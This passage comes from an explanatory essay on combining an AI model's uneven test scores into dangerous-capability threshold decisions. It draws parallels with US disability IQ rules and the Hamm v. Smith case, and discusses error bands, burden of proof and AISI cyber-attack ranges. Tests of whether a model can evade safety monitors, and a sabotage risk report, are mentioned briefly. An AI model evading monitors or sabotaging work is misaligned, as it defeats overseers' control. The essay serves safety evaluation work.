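| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. Faisal reports that Kaplan also expects a limit on loss alone to push companies toward smaller pretrained models with more reinforcement learning, which might be less safe.

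The table is strong evidence against a limit based only on loss. It doesn't show that loss is useless, and Pachocki had not proposed using it alone. Loss probably predicted capability well when models differed mainly in their pretraining, but it became a poor guide once reinforcement learning started to account for the differences. A general capability index could fail similarly if developers found a new way to improve a dangerous skill that its benchmarks don't measure.

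Kaplan would replace the single limit with a set of measures. He would combine his preferred general score, a capability index calculated after all training is finished, with direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors and with an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### Using a general index in a threshold decision

A general index works well for screening, which is a form of the relative assessment that developers already use for models well behind the leading ones. Among Model M's experts whose composite is below average, only about 0.8% score above 115 on any given test, and at most 4% on at least one of the five.

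The screen is less reliable for models trained for a narrow purpose. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model may have a low index score despite being very capable in its own domain. A biology model that can't write an essay or solve an equation might score poorly on a general index and still be a company's most dangerous system. Developers would need to send such models for specialist testing whatever their overall score.

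An index is also good for following a trend, since it combines many benchmarks and keeps rising when models master one of them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, a record and higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. A developer that sees a jump like that has reason to repeat its dangerous-capability tests before the next scheduled round. For this purpose, the error in the index matters more than its absolute value. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes a change in Epoch's method that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates, and Epoch now publishes a 90% interval with each score.

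Setting the danger threshold itself at a number on the index would be a mistake. Epoch refits all the scores together as new results arrive, so a model's index can shift slightly even when its own data have not changed. More importantly, the same increase can come from very different improvements. If Model M's developer raised its error-recovery score by 21 points, the composite would go from 118 to 123. Raising its knowledge score by 21 points would increase the composite by the same amount, but the model would be no better at noticing its own mistakes.

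## Averages, weakest links and single peaks: rules for combining scores

Model M's developer set the danger threshold at a score of 100 but did not say which score has to reach it. Four of the model's five scores reach 100, and so does the composite, but the error recovery score does not. The developer needs a rule for combining these results into one verdict.

A compensatory rule, such as an average or composite, lets a high score make up for a low one. A conjunctive rule sets a minimum for each score, and all of them must be met. A driving examiner applies this kind of rule when failing someone who parks perfectly but runs a red light. A disjunctive rule requires only one high enough score, as when a school admits students who excel at either music or mathematics.

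| Rule | Model M's deciding score | Threshold of 100 | Threshold of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory | Composite, 118 | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Conjunctive | Lowest score, 91 | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Disjunctive | Highest score, 130 | Crossed | Crossed |

At a threshold of 100, the compensatory and disjunctive rules give the same result. The compensatory result reflects Model M's strength across the whole battery, while the disjunctive result would be the same if the model scored 60 on everything except knowledge. At a threshold of 120, the two rules give different results.

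The rule also determines how strict a threshold is. Half of the human experts have a composite of at least 100. Only about 20% of them reach 100 on all five tests, while about 80% reach it on at least one. With ten such tests instead of five, the figures would be about 13% and 87%.

Disability assessors have the same problem with low scores rather than high ones. The National Research Council's *Mental Retardation* (2002), a report on eligibility for US disability benefits, describes simulations of how many people would qualify under different rules about everyday skills. More people qualified when the rule required a low score in one area rather than two, and when it covered nine or ten areas rather than four.

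Measurement error affects the rules differently too. Suppose a model's true score is 105 on all five tests, so it exceeds a threshold of 100 under any rule. Its average obtained score would be at least 100 about 97% of the time, but all five scores would reach 100 only about 34% of the time. A model whose true scores are all 95 has about a 66% chance of reaching 100 on at least one test. Near a threshold, then, a conjunctive rule tends to miss dangerous systems and a disjunctive rule tends to raise false alarms, and adding tests makes both problems worse.

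### A disability rule for uneven profiles

The US Social Security Administration pays benefits to people whose disabilities prevent them from working. Its listing 12.05, for intellectual disorder, contains a rule written for people whose IQ scores disagree. According to the Social Security Administration's *12.00 Mental Disorders*, a person can meet the IQ requirement with a full-scale score of 70 or below. A person with a full-scale score of 71 to 75 can also meet it if their verbal or performance score is 70 or below. (A performance score measures reasoning with visual and spatial material.)

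Four invented applicants show how this works:

| Full-scale score | Verbal score | Performance score | Meets the IQ requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | 74 | 72 | Yes |
| 73 | 68 | 82 | Yes |
| 73 | 74 | 76 | No |
| 77 | 66 | 92 | No |

The rule is mainly compensatory, since the full-scale score comes first and a high part score can offset a low one. A low part score matters only when the full-scale score is just above the cut-off. The fourth applicant has the lowest verbal score but doesn't qualify.

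An older version of the listing gave single scores more weight. A verbal, performance or full-scale IQ score of 60 through 70 could count if the person also had another physical or mental impairment, according to the text a federal court in Oklahoma quoted in *Robles v. Commissioner of Social Security* (2014). The fourth applicant could have met that IQ requirement.

The agency gave its reasons for the change in *Revised Medical Criteria for Evaluating Mental Disorders* (2016). Some members of the public had wanted it to keep using the lowest score. Others objected that one low part score cannot show that someone's *general* intellectual functioning is low, as the definition of the disorder requires. The agency mostly agreed with the objectors. In its experience, the full-scale score was the most reliable evidence that a person had an intellectual disability rather than some other impairment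 affecting cognition.

The agency added the exception for scores of 71 to 75 largely because the National Research Council had advised that certain part scores could be appropriate evidence in that range. The exception also partly answered people who had asked the agency to allow for measurement error. Raising the cut-off to 75 would have had a much larger effect. By the Council's figures, 5.48% of people score 75 or below, and 2.68% score 70 or below.

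The Social Security Administration's *Using Intelligence Tests to Evaluate Cognitive Disorders, Including Intellectual Disorder* (2023) tells staff to ignore low part scores on the working memory and processing speed indexes here. Both scores used to qualify must also come from the same test on the same day, so nobody can qualify by combining their worst results from several years.

An applicant must also have serious limitations in everyday functioning, and evidence must support the conclusion that the disorder began before age 22. No IQ score, however low, can make up for failing either requirement, so the listing as a whole is conjunctive.

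The Social Security Administration applies a weakest-link rule to everyday functioning. One area it rates is the ability to concentrate, persist and maintain pace. If a person has a marked limitation in pace but only mild ones in concentration and persistence, the agency rates the limitation in the whole area as marked. It explains that a work task requires all three abilities, so a limitation in any one may prevent the person from finishing it.

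The agency therefore averages scores to assess general intelligence but looks for the weakest part to judge whether someone can complete a task. The two rules are consistent because they serve different purposes. A developer choosing a rule for a danger threshold should likewise start from how the harm would happen.

### Matching the rule to the harm

A compensatory rule suits a harm that depends on the total contribution of different skills. Anthropic's threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress partly fits this description. A model that writes code extremely fast might double the pace of research even if its choice of experiments is mediocre, though past some point the poor choices would limit further acceleration.

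A disjunctive rule suits a harm that can come about through several routes, each sufficient by itself. A model that can do catastrophic damage through one route is dangerous even if it cannot use the others.

Many dangerous projects, however, have stages that must all succeed. A conjunctive rule fits these projects better than an average does, but a list of minimum scores doesn't show how likely the whole project is to succeed. The developer needs a success rate for each stage to estimate that.

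### One weak stage in a chain

Suppose the dangerous task has five necessary stages, each relying mainly on one of the five skills that Model M's developer tested. The model's success rates are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.40, with the lowest at the error-recovery stage. These rates are additional assumptions, since a score of 91 relative to experts doesn't imply any particular success rate.

The average is 0.78, which looks rather high. But if success at one stage doesn't affect the chances at the next, the probability of completing all five is:

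0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.23

Even if the model never failed at the other four stages, the weak stage would limit it to completing the whole chain 40% of the time. But a model with a success rate of 0.78 at every stage would complete the chain only 29% of the time, so most of the drop from 0.78 comes from having five stages rather than from the uneven profile.

Retrying the weak stage makes a large difference. If the model always notices a failure and its tries are independent, three tries raise its success rate at that stage to 0.784 (1 − 0.60³) and its chance of completing the chain to 0.46. A person or software tool that raised the stage's success rate to 0.80 would have almost the same effect.

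| Weak stage | Success at that stage | Success for the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| One try | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Up to three tries, half of failures noticed | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Up to three tries, all failures noticed | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| One try with help from a person or tool | 0.80 | 0.47 |

Model M may be unable to use its extra tries because it is weak at noticing its own mistakes. If it carries on without noticing a failure, three tries are no better than one. Adding an automatic check that reports each failure could therefore be more dangerous than further increasing the model's knowledge.

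Retries also help less when failures have a common cause. Suppose the model can handle 40% of the situations that arise at the weak stage but never the other 60%. Its success rate is still 0.40, but repeating the stage doesn't raise it.

An attacker who can't tell which stage failed might instead start again from the beginning. With independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 55% after three and 93% after ten. Retrying helps most when attempts use few resources and failures attract no attention. If each attempt uses up scarce materials or risks discovery, the attacker may never get a second one.

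### When one weakness is enough

Model M's poor error recovery makes it safe only if every route to the harm requires that skill, the success rate stays very low even with repeated attempts, and the people using the model cannot supply the skill themselves. A rate of 0.40 fails the second condition for most catastrophic harms, because a 23% chance of success is too high to be safe.

If the rate at the weak stage were 0.02 instead, one attempt would complete the chain about 1% of the time, and three tries at the weak stage would raise this only to about 3%. But the weakness would still offer little protection against a capable user. A person whose own success rates at the five stages are 0.30, 0.30, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.80 would complete the chain alone about 1% of the time. If the person and the model each handled the stages they were better at, they would succeed 47% of the time, whether the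 model's rate at the weak stage was 0.40 or 0.02.

This calculation assumes that the person knows when to rely on the model, which a beginner may not. It still shows why a weakness can make a system safer when it acts alone but do little to prevent misuse, because the weakness matters for misuse only if the user shares it.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington policy research institute CSIS, describes the same idea with ladders and gates. A gate is the point where a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular person or group. Their ladder is what they already have, such as money, expertise, materials and staff, and AI can add missing rungs. So the same model may take a well-equipped laboratory to the gate while leaving a novice far below it.

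An AI model can explain a process, but it can't supply the equipment or raw materials that some steps require. CSIS cites evidence that AI helped non-experts write a laboratory plan, while a separate trial with models from mid-2025 found no significant effect on completing several stages of physical work. A physical bottleneck is better protection than a low test score because the developer's next training run won't remove it, though it doesn't stop someone who already has the materials.

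### Bottleneck assessments

A bottleneck assessment applies this reasoning to a safety decision. It tests whether a model supplies a necessary skill that people now lack. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer can argue that risk is sufficiently low, even without safeguards, by showing that key bottlenecks would remain if the model were widely available.

For this argument, the developer only has to show that the model lacks one necessary skill, not that it is weak elsewhere. The reverse inference is less certain, because a model that removes every bottleneck on the experts' list may still fail because of one they overlooked. The Frontier Model Forum therefore suggests adding precautionary safeguards or doing further assessments at that point.

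Model M's score of 91 is below the average for experts, but it is not necessarily a remaining bottleneck. A novice would probably score much lower and might still benefit from the model's help. The pass mark for a bottleneck test should be based on what the task requires, which may be far below 100 on an expert scale.

### Irregular's capability levels

*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, published by the AI security company Irregular, describes a method for turning success rates into levels and then combining them. Evaluators first sort tasks for one capability by difficulty and run each task several times. They then plot the success rate at each difficulty. The rate usually starts near 100% and falls towards zero as difficulty increases. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses a rate chosen in advance, such as 10%.

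Suppose Model M's success rates on error-recovery tasks at difficulty levels 1 to 5 are 95%, 70%, 35%, 12% and 2%. If evaluators score the model by the difficulty at which its success rate falls to 10%, a straight line between the last two points gives a score of 4.2. With a 50% standard, the same results would give a score of 2.6.

The low standard makes sense if an attacker can repeat the task. An attacker with a 10% chance of success on each try has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. For a task that allows only one try, a level based on a 10% success rate overstates what the model can reliably do. Irregular acknowledges that reducing the curve to one number loses information but argues that decisions often require one.

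The next step is to combine the levels. Irregular observes that an attacker can usually carry out a threat with several different combinations of capabilities. Each combination has its own minimum requirements, and a model poses the risk if it meets all the requirements for any one combination.

On one route, Model M might work alone and need at least 100 on all five tests. On another, a user might catch its mistakes, and it would need at least 110 on knowledge, troubleshooting, tool use and planning but have no minimum for error recovery. Model M misses the first route's minimum because it scored 91 on error recovery, but it qualifies for the second because its lowest relevant score is 112. One route is enough under Irregular's rule, so Model M poses the risk. This rule is the most sensible one for a jagged system because a low score can rule out one route without ruling out all of them.

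The weakest-link rule can still overstate what a model can do. If a model barely meets a 10% standard on each of five necessary stages, and gets one try at each, it will complete the whole chain only once in 100,000 attempts. Evaluators can allow for this by setting the required difficulty well above what the real task demands, or they can test the whole chain instead.

### Testing whole chains

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on both single cybersecurity skills and whole sequences of attack steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, describes a "narrow" suite of self-contained tasks, each covering only some of the skills a real attack would need. AISI's cyber ranges are simulated networks on which a model must complete a whole sequence of steps. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*,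 the two ranges are a corporate network with 32 steps and an industrial control system with seven.

By May, two models could reliably solve almost all of the narrow suite. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time. Neither was as reliable on the ranges. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the corporate range in six of ten attempts. It completed the industrial range, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed the corporate range in three of ten.

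One would expect this gap when many steps must all succeed. Finishing 32 equally difficult, independent steps 60% of the time requires a success rate of 98.4% on each. But other factors also matter, since Mythos Preview did worse on the seven-step range than on the 32-step one. The measured success rate is also uncertain, because six successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

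Evaluators can also record how far a model gets before it fails. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis of public test results, points out that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, never finished the range but reached step 28 of 32 in its best attempt. It argues that the first completion of the range by Mythos Preview therefore didn't imply a large jump in capability.

A simple calculation supports that argument. Suppose all 32 steps are equally difficult and an attempt ends at the first failure:

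| Success rate per step | Average steps completed | Attempts that finish |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 3% |
| 95% | 15 | 19% |
| 98% | 23 | 52% |

Steady improvement at each step can take a model from almost never finishing to finishing half the time. A developer who watched only completions might therefore see no sign of trouble until shortly before the model crossed the threshold. Partial progress is the better early warning, although completion is closer to the harm that a threshold describes. Partial progress also matters for misuse, because a skilled person might be able to do the last four steps without the model.

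A model that completes a range might still fail against a real target. In these tests, models start with access to a network that nobody is defending. AISI notes that the ranges also lack defensive tools and penalties for actions that would set off an alert. A model can therefore make detectable mistakes and try again, so its chance of completing the same steps against a defender who is watching could be much lower. AISI was adding active defenses to its tests.

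Other features of the tests make the models look weaker than they are. AISI capped the amount of text a model could process on each narrow task, and success rates were much higher without the cap. On the ranges, performance kept improving as models got more computing power, with no sign of a plateau.

In a defensive exercise on its own research platform, AISI found that one model could discover a weakness that took five chained steps to exploit. The search cost less than £150. An attacker could afford many attempts at that price, so a modest success rate per attempt would be little reassurance.

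### How developers reach one verdict

No leading developer publishes a formula for converting a set of test scores into a threshold decision, but their thresholds do have a logical structure. OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity and Anthropic's threshold for automated research can each be reached by meeting either of two conditions. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns a project carried out from start to finish, which implies a chain of necessary stages.

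OpenAI comes closest to a scoring rule, because it sets an indicative score for each automated test. But it doesn't say how many tests a model must pass, or whether a low score on one stage of a biological task can offset high scores on the others. The Safety Advisory Group weighs the results instead. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, notes that the framework doesn't discuss the details of the capability evaluations.

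OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, after internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. It gives no rule that an outsider could apply to the same scores to check the conclusion.

Anthropic has moved further from fixed scores. Its May 2025 policy allowed it to release a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, but the policy did not define that distance numerically.

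In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but qualified its confidence in ruling this out. Since version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company has published Risk Reports that quantify the risk from all its deployed models together.

Estimating risk is a better goal than counting passed tests, because the assessor must consider how the parts combine. A reader can check the estimate only if the report lists the routes to harm, the stages each route requires, and who or what could make up for a weak stage. Google DeepMind's framework also depends heavily on the company's internal judgment, as critics have complained.

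Some judgment is unavoidable, since no list of routes is complete and a fixed formula could miss a new one. The disability listing shows how to limit that judgment. The Social Security Administration presumes that an obtained IQ score is accurate unless evidence suggests otherwise. Only qualified experts may conclude that the score is inaccurate, and they must support that conclusion with evidence such as the person's history or behavior during the test.

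A developer could similarly write down its routes and minimum scores before testing and require written reasons for any departure from them. It might have to show the most sensitive details only to a regulator, because a public list of routes and their weakest stages could help an attacker.

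## Scores close to a cut-off: error bands and the burden of proof

Whichever rule a developer uses to combine scores, the deciding score may be so close to the threshold that measurement error could have put it on either side. American courts face the same problem in death penalty cases, where a prisoner's life can depend on whether his IQ is above 70. One recent case involved five scores, all slightly above 70.

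### Five scores and one line

In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that executing a person with an intellectual disability is unconstitutional, but it left the states to decide who has one. Alabama requires a prisoner to prove three things: an IQ of 70 or below, serious deficits in everyday functioning, and that these problems began before age 18. He must show that each is more likely than not.

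An Alabama judge sentenced Joseph Smith to death for a murder committed during a robbery in 1997. The Supreme Court's *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) records his five IQ scores: 75 and 74 at school, 72 before his trial, and later 78 and 74 on tests given by experts for the two sides.

Smith never scored 70 or below, but the error bands around some of his scores included 70 or lower. The psychologist who gave the third test testified that a score of 72 could mean an IQ as low as 69 or as high as 75. The 95% interval around his final score of 74 ran from 70 to 79.

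Alabama's expert thought the scatter among the subtests behind Smith's final score of 74 suggested a learning disability rather than an intellectual one. But Smith's experts considered the scores consistent with mild intellectual disability, especially given measurement error and his poor results on other tests. A federal district court called it a close case. After considering how Smith managed in everyday life, it found in 2021 that he had an intellectual disability and could not be executed.

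The appeals court agreed in 2023, but it wrote that Smith "needed to prove only that the lower end of his standard-error range" was 70 or less. The Supreme Court set that decision aside in 2024 and asked whether the low end of one score had decided the case. The appeals court replied that it had weighed all the evidence together, and it ruled for Smith again.

Alabama appealed again. According to *Hamm, Commissioner AL DOC v. Smith* (2025), the Supreme Court order that accepted the case, the state complained that the lower courts had made Smith prove only that his IQ "could be" 70. The Court agreed to decide whether and how courts may consider the cumulative effect of several IQ scores.

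On May 21, 2026, the Court dismissed the case without deciding it, which left the ruling in Smith's favor in place. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, explained that none of the experts at the hearing had combined the scores by any of the methods Alabama was now proposing, so the Court had no proper record for choosing among them. Four justices dissented. Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Gorsuch joined the part of Justice Alito's dissent that discussed possible methods, but not the part that condemned the lower courts' analysis. Justice Thomas joined the whole dissent and wrote separately that the Court should overrule *Atkins*.

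### What the earlier cases require

Two earlier decisions set out how courts should treat measurement error. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the prisoner had seven valid IQ scores between 71 and 80. Florida considered other evidence of intellectual disability only if a prisoner had scored 70 or below. The Supreme Court rejected this rule because it treated a score as final when experts would look further, and because it ignored the test's imprecision.

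States must therefore account for the standard error of measurement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026), *Hall* requires states to let a prisoner who scores 75 or below present evidence about his everyday functioning.

*Moore v. Texas* (2017) concerned a score of 74 with an error range of 69 to 79. The Texas court had dismissed the lower part of the range, reasoning that the prisoner might have been depressed or made little effort, so his true score was probably higher. The Supreme Court ruled that other sources of imprecision cannot narrow a test's error range. Because the range reached 70, Texas had to consider the rest of the evidence.

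Under both decisions, an error band that reaches the cut-off is a reason to continue the inquiry, but it does not decide the case. The appeals court went further in its sentence about the lower end of Smith's range, where it treated such a band as proof of an IQ of 70 or less.

Neither decision explains how to combine several scores, but *Hall* warns that repeated tests can share a flaw and so give similar but wrong scores.

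### Seven ways to read the same scores

The parties and justices discussed at least six ways to read a set of scores. The table adds the appeals court's approach from 2023.

| Method | Result for Smith | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 74 | Ignores differences in the tests' precision |
| Mean | 74.6 | Makes a set of low scores look less unusual than it is |
| Composite | About 73.5 | Requires the correlations between the tests |
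| Overlap of 95% ranges | 73 to 77 | Gets narrower as the scores disagree more |
| Highest score | 78 | Tends to rise with every extra test |
| Lower end of the lowest score | 69 | Tends to fall with every extra test |
| Overall clinical judgment | No number | Depends on which expert the judge believes |

The mean is the most familiar method, but the American Psychological Association (2025) told the Court in a brief that averaging IQ scores is invalid. The reason is that a composite of low scores falls below their average, just as Model M's composite of 118 was above its average score of 115. Schneider (2016), in *Why Are WJ IV Cluster Scores More Extreme Than the Average*, calls this the composite score extremity effect.

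To calculate a composite, a psychologist adds up how far the scores fall below 100. Smith's total is 25 + 26 + 28 + 22 + 26, or 127 points. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.9:

composite = 100 − 127 / √(5 + 20 × 0.9) = 73.5

The 5 in the formula is the number of tests, and the 20 counts each of their ten pairs twice. The result falls to 72.3 if the correlation is 0.8 and to about 70 if it is 0.65. The Criminal Justice Legal Foundation (2025), which supported Alabama, found published correlations of 0.88 and 0.90 for two pairs of the tests Smith took, but none between his older and newer tests.

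The foundation calculated two composites to avoid guessing the missing figures. It estimated a true score of 73.3 from the three older tests, with a 95% interval of 70 to 77, and 75.7 from the two newer ones, with an interval of 72 to 79. The American Psychological Association objected that the foundation had wrongly assumed a perfect correlation between two sittings of the same test. The objection is correct, but using a correlation of 0.9 instead would lower the older estimate by only about 0.3 points.

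The definition of error makes a larger difference. With the foundation's figures for each test's standard error, the composite of 73.5 has a 95% band of about 71 to 76, which excludes 70. But tests that correlate at 0.9 do not measure exactly the same thing. If the aim is to estimate only the general ability they share, whatever is specific to each test also counts as error, and the band widens to about 69 to 78, which includes 70.

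The median has some professional support. Justice Alito cited an American Psychological Association handbook, according to which the median is a reasonable estimate if the 95% intervals of all the scores overlap. Smith's scores meet that condition because, with the usual margin of about 5 points either way, every interval includes the values from 73 to 77.

Treating this overlap as an error band would be a mistake, however, because the overlap shrinks as the scores spread further apart. If Smith's highest score had been 81 instead of 78, the overlap would have shrunk to between 76 and 77, making the estimate look more precise.

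### Are the higher scores better evidence?

Alabama suggested that a court might look only at the highest score. Justice Alito did not go that far, but he argued that higher scores are likely to be more accurate. Anxiety, lack of sleep, poor cooperation and deliberate failure all lower a score, and he quoted a psychiatrist who saw "no reason why" a test would overestimate someone's intelligence.

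That claim is too strong, because luck can raise a score as well as lower it. Suppose someone with a true IQ of 70 takes five tests, each with a standard error of 3 points. Their highest score would average about 73.5 by chance alone, and there is a 97% chance that at least one score would exceed 70. The American Psychological Association considers it unsound to choose either the highest or the lowest score. Alito's point is a good reason to doubt a particular low score if there are signs of poor effort or illness that day, but it does not justify preferring high scores in general.

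Sotomayor cited the opposite argument, from a professional association for people who work in intellectual disability. The association argues that if several scores all fall far below 100, the true score is probably lower still, because of regression to the mean. By contrast, the foundation's estimate rose to 76.1 when it combined Smith's first score of 75 with the distribution of IQ in the whole population.

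The foundation is right about regression. Very low scores contain more bad luck than average, so the best estimate of the true score is usually a little closer to the mean of the group. But the association is right that Smith's average makes his scores look less unusual than they are. Converting the average to a composite lowers it from 74.6 to 73.5, and allowing for regression raises it by only 0.2 or 0.3 points. Together, the two adjustments lower the estimate by less than a point, leaving it well above 70.

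### The statistical case in the dissent

Alito's strongest argument is about the appeals court's use of the lowest score. If errors follow a bell curve, the true score is more likely to be near the middle of the error band than at either end. Even if Smith had taken only the test on which he scored 72, the chance that his true IQ rounds to 70 or below would have been about 31%, assuming the error curve around that score shows where the true score is likely to lie.

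Smith had also scored higher on four other tests. Alito imagines a student who takes an IQ test every year and scores 71 once, in the 80s once, and 90 or above on the other ten tests. Anyone would treat the 71 as an outlier, but a rule based on the lowest score would let it outweigh all the others.

The problem gets worse with more testing, although more evidence should make a correct answer more likely. If a person has a true IQ of 76 and each test has a standard error of 3 points, a rule that subtracts one standard error from the lowest score would place this person at 70 or below about 16% of the time after one test, 58% after five and 82% after ten.

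The foundation used a Bayesian method to combine the scores, starting with the distribution of IQ in the population and updating it after each test. The chance that Smith's true IQ was 70 or below was 3.7% after the first score and 0.01% after the fifth. Starting from a distribution with a much lower mean of 70 gave the same final figure.

The 0.01% chance is too low, because the calculation treats the five errors as unrelated and assumes that all the tests measure exactly the same ability. If we count only what the tests share, the composite implies a chance of about 7%. Both figures are far below the 50% that Smith needed to exceed, so on the scores alone, Alito's argument is stronger.

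Alito and Sotomayor disagree about whether a court should consider the scores alone. Alito holds that Alabama's first requirement is an IQ of 70 or below, and that evidence about Smith's bank account or grocery shopping cannot change an estimate of his IQ. Sotomayor treats IQ as evidence of a condition, which a court may weigh with other evidence when the scores are close to the cut-off. If she is right, a judge can accept all of Alito's statistics and still rule for Smith.

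The two sides also differ about how much risk is acceptable. *Hall* rejected Florida's rule because it created an "unacceptable risk" of executing people with intellectual disabilities. Someone who considered a wrongful execution more than 13 times as bad as wrongly sparing a prisoner would spare a prisoner who had a 7% chance of being intellectually disabled. The Criminal Justice Legal Foundation replies that the risk is easier to accept because a defendant near the line can still ask the jury to treat his impairment as a reason for mercy. Better tests would not resolve this disagreement about how bad each error is.

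### Model M's score of 91

Model M's developer has a similar problem with the model's error-recovery score. The score is 91 with a standard error of 5.8 points, so its 95% band is about 80 to 102. If the danger threshold requires a model to reach 100 on every test, the result depends on this score, and the developer cannot rule out a true score of 100 or more.

But "cannot rule out" is a weak statement, because the model is probably below the threshold. If the error curve around 91 is a fair guide to the true score, there is only about a 6% chance that the true score is 100 or higher.

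A second, equivalent test could narrow the band. If Model M scored 91 again, the average of the two scores would have a standard error of 4.1 points and a band of about 83 to 99, which excludes 100. This assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated. If half of the error variance came from a source common to both tests, such as awkward software, the band would still reach about 101. *Hall* gave the same warning about repeated IQ tests.

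The burden of proof matters most for scores near the threshold. On Model M's tests, a score of 88 or below shows at the 95% level that the true score is below the threshold of 100, and a score of 112 or above shows that it is at or above the threshold. Scores from 89 to 111 are compatible with either conclusion. A score in this range counts as crossing the threshold if the developer has to prove that the model is below it, but not if a regulator has to prove that the model is above it.

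A less reliable test gives a wider range, which would run from 82 to 118 if the reliability were 0.60 instead of 0.85. Developers usually control how well the tests are made, and they could benefit from keeping a test imprecise if their models are presumed safe. Having to prove safety would give them a good reason to improve the test, which is a practical argument for putting the burden of proof on them.

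### Precautionary decisions by AI developers

The best-known decision of this kind came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections. These included stronger security against model theft and filters against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled out that its earlier models had crossed the threshold requiring these protections. It could no longer do so for Opus 4, although it had not concluded that the model had crossed the threshold. It called the protections precautionary and provisional, and it ruled out the need for the next level.

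Anthropic took a similar approach to its threshold for automated AI research in February 2026. It judged, with reservations, that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but still wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as its stricter safety standard would have required.

OpenAI also made a precautionary decision that month, treating GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as having High capability in cybersecurity. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached this level but could not rule it out. It later applied the same reasoning one level higher, when it found that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra.

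Google DeepMind builds a margin into its tests by setting an alert threshold below each Critical Capability Level. In February 2026, the company reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity, as Gemini 3 Pro had earlier, but concluded after further testing that the new model was still below the Critical Capability Level.

Google DeepMind's alert works much like the rule in *Hall*, because a result near the cut-off leads to a closer look. Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 and OpenAI's on GPT-5.3-Codex went further by applying the safeguards while it was still unclear whether the models had crossed the threshold. The appeals court took a similar step in 2023, but the developers only had to decide that it was better to act as if the threshold had been crossed, without claiming that it had.

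An alert threshold also has to allow for progress between tests. Suppose Model M's developer tests every three months and expects its error recovery score to rise by 2 points a month. To keep a 95% band from reaching 100 before the next test, the developer would subtract 11.4 points for measurement error and 6 for expected progress, which would set the alert at about 83.

### From "cannot rule out" to "treat as crossed"

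The precautionary argument starts from the premise that the results are compatible with a model above the threshold. For Model M, this is true at the 95% level but false at the 80% level, where the band runs from about 84 to 98. A developer should therefore choose the level before testing, because otherwise it could pick whichever band gives the answer it prefers.

The argument also needs a premise about who should bear the burden of proof, which no test result can settle. Without that premise, "we cannot show that the model is below the threshold" has no more force than "we cannot show that it is above." Alabama requires the prisoner to prove his disability, while Anthropic and OpenAI put the burden on themselves in the decisions above.

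The usual reason for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that wrongly omitting safeguards can do more harm than wrongly adding them. Unnecessary safeguards cost money, delay a release and lead the model to refuse some legitimate requests, but missing safeguards on a dangerous model could contribute to a catastrophe. Adding unnecessary safeguards is also easier to correct, since a developer can lift them if better tests show they aren't needed but can't recall a stolen model.

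Even if one kind of error is worse than the other, that does not justify safeguards that do not work. A filter that attackers can easily get around has drawbacks but prevents little harm, however dangerous the model is.

These considerations fit into a simple calculation. Let p be the probability that the model is above the threshold, H the expected harm from leaving such a model without the extra safeguards, and e the share of that harm the safeguards would prevent. If the safeguards cost C, they are worth applying when:

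p × e × H > C

The developer should act when p, the probability that the model is above the threshold, is greater than C / (e × H). Suppose the safeguards cost 1 unit (C) and would prevent half (e) of an expected harm of 100 units (H). The developer should then apply them if p is above 2%. For Model M, p is about 6%, so the expected benefit is 0.06 × 0.5 × 100, or 3 units, which is three times the cost. The developer should therefore apply the safeguards even though Model M is probably below the threshold.

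With other costs, the same score leads to a different decision.

| Response | Cost | Share of harm prevented | Expected harm | Act if probability is above | Lowest score that triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against a severe harm | 1 | 50% | 100 | 2% | About 88 |
| Safeguards against a smaller harm | 1 | 50% | 20 | 10% | About 93 |
| Halting development | 50 | 100% | 100 | 50% | 100 |

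Model M's score of 91 justifies safeguards in the first case but not in the second. It does not justify a halt, which in this example is so disruptive that it would be justified only if the model were more likely than not to be above the threshold. A developer can therefore reasonably add safeguards because it cannot rule out a capability, yet continue development on the same evidence. These decisions would be inconsistent only if the two responses had similar benefits and drawbacks.

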